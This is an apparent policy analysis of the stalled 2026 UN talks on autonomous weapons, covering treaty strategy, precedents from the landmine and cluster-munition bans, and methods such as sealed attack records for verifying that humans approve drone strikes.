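Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument. They proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the mandate, offered a slower version, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed to spend five years on a non-binding instrument. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

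The conference began on 16 November without an agenda, because Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups join the debate. Delegates continued in informal meetings. Later in the week Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation was obstructing on purpose, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was disappointed that the arguments over procedure had left no time to review how states were applying the convention's existing rules.

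Africanews names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Other states may also have opposed them. The Antena 3 report says South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were ready to. Both statements are unlikely to be true of France and Germany unless each government would accept a protocol without wanting one. China, which had abstained in October, was also reported to be supportive or ready. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told the news agency AFP that Beijing maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A sponsor could try to clarify China's position by asking which paragraphs of the experts' text it would accept as law.

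Consensus among 128 governments is difficult even without deliberate obstruction. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice, almost all the risk comes from a few states. If three states each had an independent 50 per cent chance of objecting and all the others were certain to accept, the text would pass one time in eight. Adding another 20 willing governments would not improve these odds.

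### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference gave the GGE two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the campaigner Magnus Løvold quotes these words from the decision and says Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said only that some delegations had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak. The GGE will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reports.

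The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But the 2019 resolution specifically called for a convention, whereas the CCW decision mentions only "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a declaration or a handbook of good practice.

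The noun in the rejected wording was also a problem. In December 2002 the CCW parties told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, without specifying that it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as a protocol, the convention's most recent. In 2007 they told the experts to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but those talks collapsed in 2011. Both mandates used the verb "negotiate", so it evidently didn't decide either outcome.

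The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" still matters. A government that has agreed to negotiate has accepted that the aim is a deal, so it will find it harder to explain why its delegates have no instructions to make concessions. If it has only agreed to elaborate, it can send technical experts, contribute to every paragraph and still maintain at the end that it never accepted the need for a new agreement. The parties will also have to decide the text's legal status once it is ready, again by consensus, so Russia can veto the content first and the status later.

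This mandate is a modest advance on the group's earlier ones. In 2021 the experts were asked to elaborate "possible measures", and from 2023 "a set of elements". Now they have to produce a whole instrument. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. Stop Killer Robots called the same wording "watered-down", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

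Supporters of a treaty can reduce the damage by drafting as if they had the mandate they wanted. If the text sets out clear duties in numbered articles, parties that later agree on a protocol will need to add little more than a preamble and rules on entry into force, whereas they will have to start again if it is a narrative summary of views.

### How two treaties left the consensus route

Both the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty began with a failure in the CCW.

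In May 1996 the parties finished revising the CCW's protocol on mines. They tightened its limits on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted a ban. At the end its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that no one had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the first drafts. At the final conference in Oslo, delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States attended and asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The others refused, and it left without a deal. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

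Norway repeated the method ten years later. In November 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets don't explode until someone picks them up. In February 2007 Norway brought 49 governments to Oslo, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Delegates adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had resisted a full ban but gave up its last cluster munitions during the conference. One clause made the treaty easier for America's allies to accept, because it lets parties take part in military operations with states that still use the weapon.

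More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 the one on cluster munitions, but China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States joined neither. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. These are solid results because the destroyed weapons can no longer injure anyone. A working paper for the review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) also credits that treaty with strengthening multilateralism, which is harder to measure.

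Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to around 3,500 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Mine Ban Treaty contributed to the decline by getting land cleared, but several wars also ended in those years.

Its effect on the states outside is less certain. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them. The cluster munitions process seems to have influenced the United States more. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo meeting, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiations in the CCW. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to use only the most reliable cluster munitions after 2018. It withdrew the promise in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older types to Ukraine.

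The consensus route did produce an agreement on mines, the weaker protocol of 1996, which China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all accepted. Among other things, it requires that anti-personnel mines be detectable and that those scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves after a set time. Russia has nevertheless used mines in Ukraine on an enormous scale, which shows that a major power's signature does not determine how it will fight.

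### Why states withdrew

Five states have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Withdrawals by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. In March 2025, Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty, which the other four had never joined.

Their governments gave similar reasons. Each of the five borders Russia or its ally Belarus and would have to slow a larger army near its own frontier. Russia never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, when an attack seemed unlikely. In the joining model, the burden of complying had been light and then grew sharply, and there was no chance that Russia, the rival, would comply.

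Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a party that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. A strict exit clause may therefore encourage nervous states to leave while they are still at peace. Norway has stayed in although it also borders Russia, so sharing that border does not by itself determine whether a state leaves.

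Autonomous drones would put the same governments under at least as much pressure. Mines delay an attacker, but a drone that works under jamming can also destroy the attacker's tanks and guns. Poland or Finland might sign a broad ban in a calm year and withdraw when war looked likely, just when the ban would begin to matter. One remedy is to divide a treaty into separate protocols, as the CCW does, so that a frontline state could accept a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects but decline a ban on weapons that target people. It could also drop one commitment later without leaving the others.

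### Should sponsors leave the CCW?

Campaigners have argued for leaving the CCW since at least 2021. After that year's conference Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said that committed states should lead an outside process like those on landmines and cluster munitions. A spokeswoman for Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as Austria and New Zealand to begin one. In 2026 both countries were back in Geneva, asking the CCW for a mandate. Either they thought the experts' text might still be worth waiting for, or they doubted that enough military powers would join them in an outside process.

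The argument for leaving the CCW is stronger now than it was in 2021. States have worked through it for 13 years and the experts have finished a text, but Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". There is little reason to expect it to accept a binding protocol in 2028, and armies are already buying the weapons and coming to depend on them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said during the conference that states can conclude a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The cluster munitions talks took that long. Staying also has risks. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

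An outside forum could also deal with more than the conduct of war, which is the CCW's subject. Human Rights Watch argues that talks under the General Assembly could consider ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and the risk of an arms race. Talks there would also include the more than 60 UN members that are not parties to the CCW. On the last day in November, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because several such states had been shut out of the negotiations.

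The first argument for staying in the existing forum is that the countries best documented as developing and using autonomous weapons look unlikely to join a strict treaty soon. These are Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States. A treaty banning mines could still get a great deal of land cleared without Russia or the United States, because armies and rebel groups in dozens of poor countries had laid them. Shaming countries that stay outside a treaty would also work less well for autonomous weapons, because those countries could more easily deny what they did. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost a leg, and nobody could dispute what had happened. After a drone strike, investigators may need weeks to find out whether a person or the software chose the target.

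Leaving could also waste the one thing the United States and Russia have agreed on, the description of the weapons in the experts' text. A new conference would be free to copy it, but the two states accepted it in a forum where they had a veto, and they could disown it once other states put it in a treaty they opposed.

These objections are good reasons not to expect an outside treaty to restrain the major powers soon, but it could still be useful. Around 100 states appear to want binding rules, and most of them do not yet have autonomous weapons. A treaty could keep many of them from buying any and stop their companies from supplying parts. Its main effect would be to slow the spread of these weapons to new armies.

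Sponsors can also use both forums at once, as they did on cluster munitions from 2007. The outside talks probably helped to change the American position inside the CCW. But in 2011, the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty from the outside talks, blocked the protocol because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. That left the major powers with no specific rule on the weapon. Sponsors who start a second process on autonomous weapons should decide beforehand whether they would let a weaker CCW protocol pass if it clearly stated that it did not replace the stricter treaty.

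On balance it seems best to stay in the GGE for the two years of its mandate and to prepare the alternative openly. Leaving at once would give up talks in which the Americans, at least, were looking for a compromise, but staying without a deadline would reward the tactics Russia used in November. The seven sponsors could announce a test for the end of 2027, for instance that the GGE has a complete draft written as articles, with disagreement confined to a few marked passages. If the group fails the test, they could ask the General Assembly in autumn 2028 to convene a negotiating conference that decides by a two-thirds vote. The United States, Russia and China could attend and argue for changes, but none of them could veto the text.

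An Assembly conference is preferable to a purely private initiative, because any UN member can take part without an invitation and abstainers such as China may find it easier to attend. The sponsors would need money, a draft and a host for the preparatory meetings, as Canada and Norway had, so they should start well before 2028. They should also include a clause on operations with allies outside the treaty, because most NATO members would probably stay away without one.

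A treaty of this kind would do little to prevent an accidental clash between Chinese and American forces. A bilateral rule against unapproved autonomous attacks on each other's ships and aircraft would address that danger faster, and no other country in Geneva could block it.

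## Checking whether states keep the commitment

States that promise each other to require human approval for every attack will want to know whether the others keep the promise. This is hard to check, mainly because the same drone can attack with or without approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a weapon stop waiting for a "go" signal could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. An inspector could confirm the setting during a visit but not afterward.

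Inspectors can count and photograph nuclear missiles, and experts can independently confirm these physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds nothing comparable for AI. States could instead limit visible hardware. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings are hard to hide. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, estimated that around 40 countries already had armed drones and thought they would not give them up soon. Scharre and Lamberth mention limits on size, weight or payload. These would reduce the damage an autonomous drone could do, but would not show whether a human had approved its attacks.

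Recent research on checking AI agreements mostly concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out what a state is doing with thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as the chips' power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, which their methods don't necessarily cover. A drone can run AI on an onboard computer, without a data centre. The computer that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones starts at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

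Whistleblower programmes are probably the easiest of the six to adapt. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so the employer can't tell who talked. Drone operators could do the same. A few soldiers could keep one unapproved attack secret, but a brigade that made such attacks every day would have many potential witnesses.

### What outsiders can see

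Most evidence is more useful for exposing a breach than for proving compliance. The table shows what other governments, journalists and researchers could check for each of the five candidate commitments.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launch | Doctrine, national law, tenders for warning software, announced exercises | How software would sort and present warnings in a crisis |
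| No AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems | Rules on who may approve cyber operations, traces in the victim's network | Whether a person chose the target |
| Human judgement and control over force | Doctrine, training, wreckage, footage, the speed and scale of attacks | What the operator knew and considered |
| Testing and legal review | Published procedures, contracts that require tests | Whether the tests resembled real use |
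| Notification of AI incidents | Test messages, incidents that became public without a warning | Incidents that nobody else noticed |

Doctrine and law are the easiest evidence to obtain. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that an army has to fit autonomous weapons into its doctrine, organisation and training. If a state promises that humans will approve targets but its drone course stops teaching operators to do so, other governments can ask why. They can also send observers to exercises, as European states do under an agreement called the Vienna Document, and compare the number of drones in the air with the number of operators. However, an army could keep the commitment only while observers are present.

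Procurement records vary in value as evidence. The Pentagon's 2026 tender for missile-warning software lists automated workflows as an option, so a rival can learn that the option may exist but not when officers would use it. A purchase of cheap civilian computers reveals even less. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that a weapon's software and the evidence from testing it determine whether anyone can show that the weapon behaves predictably. A contract that requires the supplier to hand over its simulation and flight data is therefore better evidence than the number of drones ordered.

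Investigators can learn more from wreckage than from any document. According to Tom's Hardware, the computer modules recovered after the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read the stored images of the terrain and the code that listed what the software had learned to attack. Air defence officials also said the group of about six drones had emitted no radio signals. Other Russian drones with the same type of computer had no antennas for remote control, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that no one was steering the drones, though they come from one side in the war. A missing antenna alone would prove less, since operators steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable.

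Investigators were also lucky that the drones they examined were unencrypted. Kallenborn expects sophisticated military drones to use encryption or destroy themselves, and Russia has good reason to encrypt the next batch. He considers it strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous if it lacks a specialised AI chip, but finding one proves little because the chip may only help a human operator steer.

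Footage usually shows the target and the explosion, but not who chose the target. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. According to A News, public information five years later still does not always show how far humans took part in a particular attack.

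The speed of an attack can suggest that drones struck without an operator's approval. Suppose 100 drones hit separate targets within a minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds to examine and approve each one. The army would need at least 34 operators to approve them all in that minute. If intelligence shows only five at the control post, either nobody approved most of the attacks or somebody approved them in advance. Drones flying to fixed coordinates could produce the same pattern, so investigators would also have to check whether the drones changed course in response to moving targets.

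### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to show, after an attack, that a human had approved it. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who support limits on military robots. The army would keep the full record of each attack and give inspectors only a code they could use to check whether anyone had changed the record.

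1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal electronic key, and the weapon won't work without both. The record therefore identifies them.
2. The control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands given, from just before the selection of the target to just after the order to attack.
3. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, runs this record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file from the code.
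4. The glass box stores the code with the time and sends it to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately notes when the weapon fires. If it holds the code, and the order came before the shot, the weapon was in contact with this control station.
5. An international organisation collects the codes. Months later it can ask the army for the record of a particular attack and run it through the same function. If the codes match, the record is the one that the army sealed at the time.

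The delay protects current operations, and Altmann thinks it would rarely need to be much longer than a year. He thinks the organisation could check attacks chosen at random or investigate a specific suspicion. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

That seems right for a large drone that fires missiles and returns, but a second box could add noticeably to the price of a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Such a drone also destroys its box when it hits the target. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before impact, but admits that the rules for these weapons still need work. Jamming can cut the link, so the exchange has to take place before that happens. Target lock makes this possible, since the operator picks the truck before the drone loses contact.

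An enemy that stole the database of codes could use the times stored with them to see how often each control station attacked. Altmann says a stolen database would give an enemy no useful intelligence, but that is true only of the codes themselves. An army could reduce the risk by sending the organisation one combined code for each day's attacks and keeping the individual codes itself until an audit.

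Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the codes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. States could test this with one brigade in an exercise before they agree on a treaty. The final GGE text no longer includes traceability, so a drafter who wants sealed records will have to add a separate duty to keep them.

### How many records to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of the records, using the same arithmetic as for software trials. If a share p of attacks lacked approval, the chance that n records include at least one unapproved attack is

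1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of attacks lacked approval, a random sample of 59 records has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. If 1 per cent lacked approval, inspectors need 299 records for the same chance. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 records work about as well for 10,000 attacks as for a million.

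A random check of 59 records from 10,000 attacks could find nothing wrong even if nearly 500 of the attacks were unapproved. Random checks are also unlikely to find a single important breach. If one unapproved attack among the 10,000 nearly started a war, a sample of 299 records would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. An agreement therefore needs both random checks and a right to request the record of a specific attack.

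The calculation also assumes that the archive contains every attack. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, 500 of them without approval, and leaves 450 of these out of the archive. The chance that a sample of 59 includes an unapproved attack falls from 95 to about 27 per cent. If the army leaves out all 500, a sample of any size will include none of them.

A seal can't solve this problem, because it only protects records that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction with the example of a firm whose AI system sends emails. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To check this, an auditor compares the AI system's log with the records of a mail server that every message must pass through. An email that appears in the server's records but not in the log shows that the log is incomplete.

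No independent system records every attack on a battlefield, but investigators can check whether the archive includes attacks they know about from wreckage, footage or a rival's sensors. If the army left out 5 per cent of its attacks at random, checking 59 known attacks would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one omission. An army that cheated carefully would omit attacks that nobody else saw, so inspectors should also compare the number of drones issued to a unit with the numbers lost, returned and recorded as used. This check could still miss unregistered drones.

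The records also have to be genuine. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which concerns civilian AI systems, warns that a sealed record does not prove who wrote it or that its contents are true. An army could seal a forged approval as securely as a real one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes a comparison with aviation, where the manufacturer seals the flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it. A log kept by the crew is also useful, but it is only as reliable as the crew. For weapons, someone other than the army would have to build or inspect the glass boxes.

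Zhao also distinguishes a click from an authorisation. In the email example, the chat window recorded that a user had confirmed a message, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The military equivalent of an authorisation would be an approval for one target and a limited time, issued by a system that the targeting software can't alter. A general approval given in the morning would not cover a truck that the drone found in the afternoon.

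Even a complete and genuine record can't show that the operator exercised judgement. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation, which found that Maven had probably used old data that still listed the school in Minab as a military compound. A record of the Minab strike could show a valid approval by an authorised officer and so pass the audit, although it would also help investigators by preserving what the officer had seen.

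Inspectors could look for warning signs, such as targets approved in two seconds or an operator who never rejects one. Experiments on automation bias suggest inspectors would find such signs. Gubrud and Altmann set a much stricter standard, under which a commander must hold fire unless able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Few modern headquarters could meet this standard, because they use software to sort far more imagery than people can watch.

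### Commitments that nobody can inspect

States respect some bans without any system for checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect. These weapons offer little that an army can't get in other ways, so the bans are easier to keep than a ban on drones that keep working when jammed.

A state that values a weapon more may still hold back if it expects its enemy to respond in kind, but the enemy has to notice the breach. It would usually notice poison gas, but the crew of a missile battery hit by a drone may never learn whether a human approved the attack. A state may also give up human approval because it wrongly believes its rival has done so.

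Military self-interest is more reliable where losing control would mainly hurt the state itself. No leader wants software to start a nuclear war, and commanders don't want drones that mistake their own trucks for the enemy's. But where communications are jammed on the battlefield, the same self-interest favours autonomy.

Domestic law gives officials and soldiers a reason to object before a breach happens. Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring soldiers to report violations and refuse to take part in them. But governments can change or reinterpret their own rules. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that Ukrainian rules had stopped further tests of his autonomous quadcopters. In 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware. Either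 the rules had exceptions or the government set them aside under the pressure of war.

A breach can also damage a state's reputation. Wan and colleagues argue that because of the cluster munitions treaty, even states outside it harm their reputations by using these weapons, although Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly. The United States never ratified the landmine ban but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In 2024, however, it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. A government that breaks a rule on human approval can expect less criticism, because it can more plausibly deny the breach.

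### When one side suspects a breach

In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. Moscow claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States protested for years, in public and in the commission the two governments set up for such disputes, but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The 1972 treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. By contrast, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, after Washington accused Moscow in 2014 of testing a banned missile and Moscow denied it.

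A procedure can give a government the chance to correct a violation before the other side leaves the agreement, though it can't make the government admit one. Suppose two rival states have agreed that a named commander must approve each autonomous attack on the other's forces. A drone then damages one state's patrol boat, and that state finds no radio receiver in the drone's wreckage.

The owner should first ask privately, through a standing commission of officers and lawyers. The query would give the time, the place and the serial numbers on the parts, so that the owner doesn't have to reveal intelligence sources. The other government would have, say, seven days to confirm that it has a sealed record and 60 days to show it to an intermediary that both accept. The intermediary would report only whether the record shows an approval before the attack.

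The two governments could use Zhao's three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim that a human approved the attack, contradicts it, or leaves the question undecidable. Crashes and fires will often make a case undecidable, so the governments should agree beforehand that one such case is not a breach. Several from the same unit would justify additional checks. If a government refuses to produce any record, the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as Baker and colleagues describe for AI agreements in general.

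If the evidence contradicts the claim, the remedy should depend on the cause. If the cause was a software fault, the owner could pay for the damage and ground that type of drone until it has repaired and tested the software. If a local commander switched off the approval step, the government could discipline the commander and accept a larger random sample from that unit for a year. If the government deliberately broke the commitment, the injured state could suspend a matching part of its own duties for a fixed period, while both sides keep the commission and the incident channel open. Suspension would let the injured state respond without leaving the agreement altogether, which is what five states did with the landmine treaty.

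Those who establish the facts should not also decide on the punishment. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance but leaves enforcement mainly to states. If a major power breaks the commitment, other states may be able to do little more than publicize the breach and suspend their own compliance in return. They should wait before publicizing it, because a government that has publicly denied a breach will find it harder to correct the breach quietly.

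### Are unverifiable pledges worth making?

Altmann thinks arms control needs verification because even an honest state will secretly keep a forbidden weapon if it fears that others are doing so. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight at all. They argue that such agreements have nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, complains more generally that without binding law, responsibility for autonomous weapons is spread among programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

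Wan and colleagues' best example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union had joined it but ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification. Wan and colleagues fear a similar outcome for military AI, with voluntary reports in which every state gives itself the highest rating.

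Defenders of unverifiable pledges can point out that Wan and colleagues counted how many agreements lack oversight, not how often states broke them. A pledge also gives officials, journalists and rivals a standard for judging conduct. Gubrud and Altmann, who want strong verification, would still begin with a declaration to forgo fully autonomous weapons, because it would set a goal and allow time to work out detailed limits. They argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating, though none is perfect.

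Governments can also use the lack of verification as an excuse for opposing an agreement. Altmann says opponents of past agreements sometimes called them unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. The US commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research to change that. A government that makes this objection but declines to fund such research probably has other reasons for opposing an agreement.

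Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth making depends mostly on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them, so the Soviet programme, though dangerous, did not make that decision foolish. A state would also lose little if its rival broke a pledge on nuclear launch. An army that gives up autonomous drones has more to lose, so it should at least insist on sealed records and the right to request specific ones, and keep the ability to restore its own drones quickly if its rival stops answering requests.

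## Extending a first agreement step by step

States can extend an agreement by bringing in other states, widening its scope to more weapons or activities, giving it a firmer legal status, or improving the means of checking compliance. A negotiator who hopes that a narrow commitment on military AI will grow should decide early which of these matters most, because some have been much easier to achieve than others.

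| First step | What came next | Interval | How the agreement grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899: no bombs from balloons, for five years | 1907: renewal without France, Germany and Russia | 8 years | It did not |
| 1922: treaty restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships, never in force | 1930: binding rule; 1936: the same rule, open to all states | 8 and 6 years | Firmer legal status, then more states |
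| 1925: no use of chemical or biological weapons in war | 1972: no possession of biological weapons; 1993: no possession of chemical weapons, with inspections | 47 and 21 years | Wider scope, with better checking for chemical weapons only |
| 1963: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | 1974: size limit on underground tests; 1996: full ban, still not in force | 11 and 22 years | Wider scope, better checking |
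| 1995: no blinding lasers | 2001: extension to civil wars | 6 years | More states, slightly wider scope |
| 2015: eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace | 2021: endorsement by all UN members; 2025: agreement on permanent talks | 6 and 4 years | More states |
| 2022: US pledge not to test missiles that destroy satellites | 2025: 38 states with the same pledge | Under 3 years | More states |

Agreements usually gained new signatures within a few years. States that banned something important they had previously allowed, or let inspectors in, took decades to do so.

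### Nuclear testing, 1963 to 1996

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference of scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). US Air Force analysts then reported that small tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. The analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that it took several years to find the mistake, and by then the dispute over inspections had hardened.

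A narrower treaty broke the deadlock. The Cuban missile crisis had made a deal seem more urgent, and the public feared radioactive fallout from explosions in the open air. In May 1963, 34 US senators proposed a treaty that left out underground tests, according to an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had rejected this idea for years but now accepted it, and the three governments signed the treaty that August. It needed no inspectors because each side could detect above-ground explosions from outside the other's territory.

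In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers detect large explosions most reliably, so the limit was easier to check than a full ban, and it left both sides free to develop most of the weapons they wanted. Even so, the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. By then American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the two governments had agreed on much more thorough checks.

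The full ban of 1996 became possible after the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow stopped testing. In 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent, they also set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. The ban still can't enter into force because, of the 44 states that must ratify it, eight have not and Russia has revoked its ratification, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

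The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has never gained legal force, but it has improved checks on testing and mostly changed states' behaviour. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty's organisation also runs a worldwide monitoring network. The ban may not hold, since President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests, though none had followed by September 2026.

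### From using poison gas to possessing it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind, so they were promising only not to use such weapons first, and they had a reason to keep stockpiles. Italy had joined the protocol but still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935.

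Britain made the next step possible in 1968 by proposing to deal with biological weapons separately. The United States gave them up in 1969, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate treaty in 1971. Some governments feared that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons, so the 1972 convention obliges its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which they did for another 21 years.

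The talks on chemical weapons succeeded after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, the Soviet Union had agreed to short-notice inspections, and the Cold War had ended. The 1993 convention created an inspectorate, which has since confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, but undeclared weapons remain a concern. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 161 to 9 to condemn the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain (United Nations, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*). It also noted that Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete.

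In 1972, biological weapons seemed easier to ban than chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Governments that accept an unverified ban because it is easy to get may later find that nobody is willing to put political effort into adding verification.

### Lasers, cyber norms and satellites

The 1995 protocol to the CCW bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly begun to acquire them, and the United States, which had resisted a ban, changed its mind shortly before the final talks. About 110 states have joined. In 2001 the parties to the CCW extended the convention and its protocols to civil wars, for states that accept the amendment. Lasers that only dazzle are still legal, though misusing one can injure an eye. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of injuring two of its airmen with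 such a laser.

Some agreements are complete after one step, and this ban may be one of them. Nobody has turned it into a wider treaty on lasers, but its sponsors wanted to stop armies from blinding soldiers on a large scale, and no army is known to have done so.

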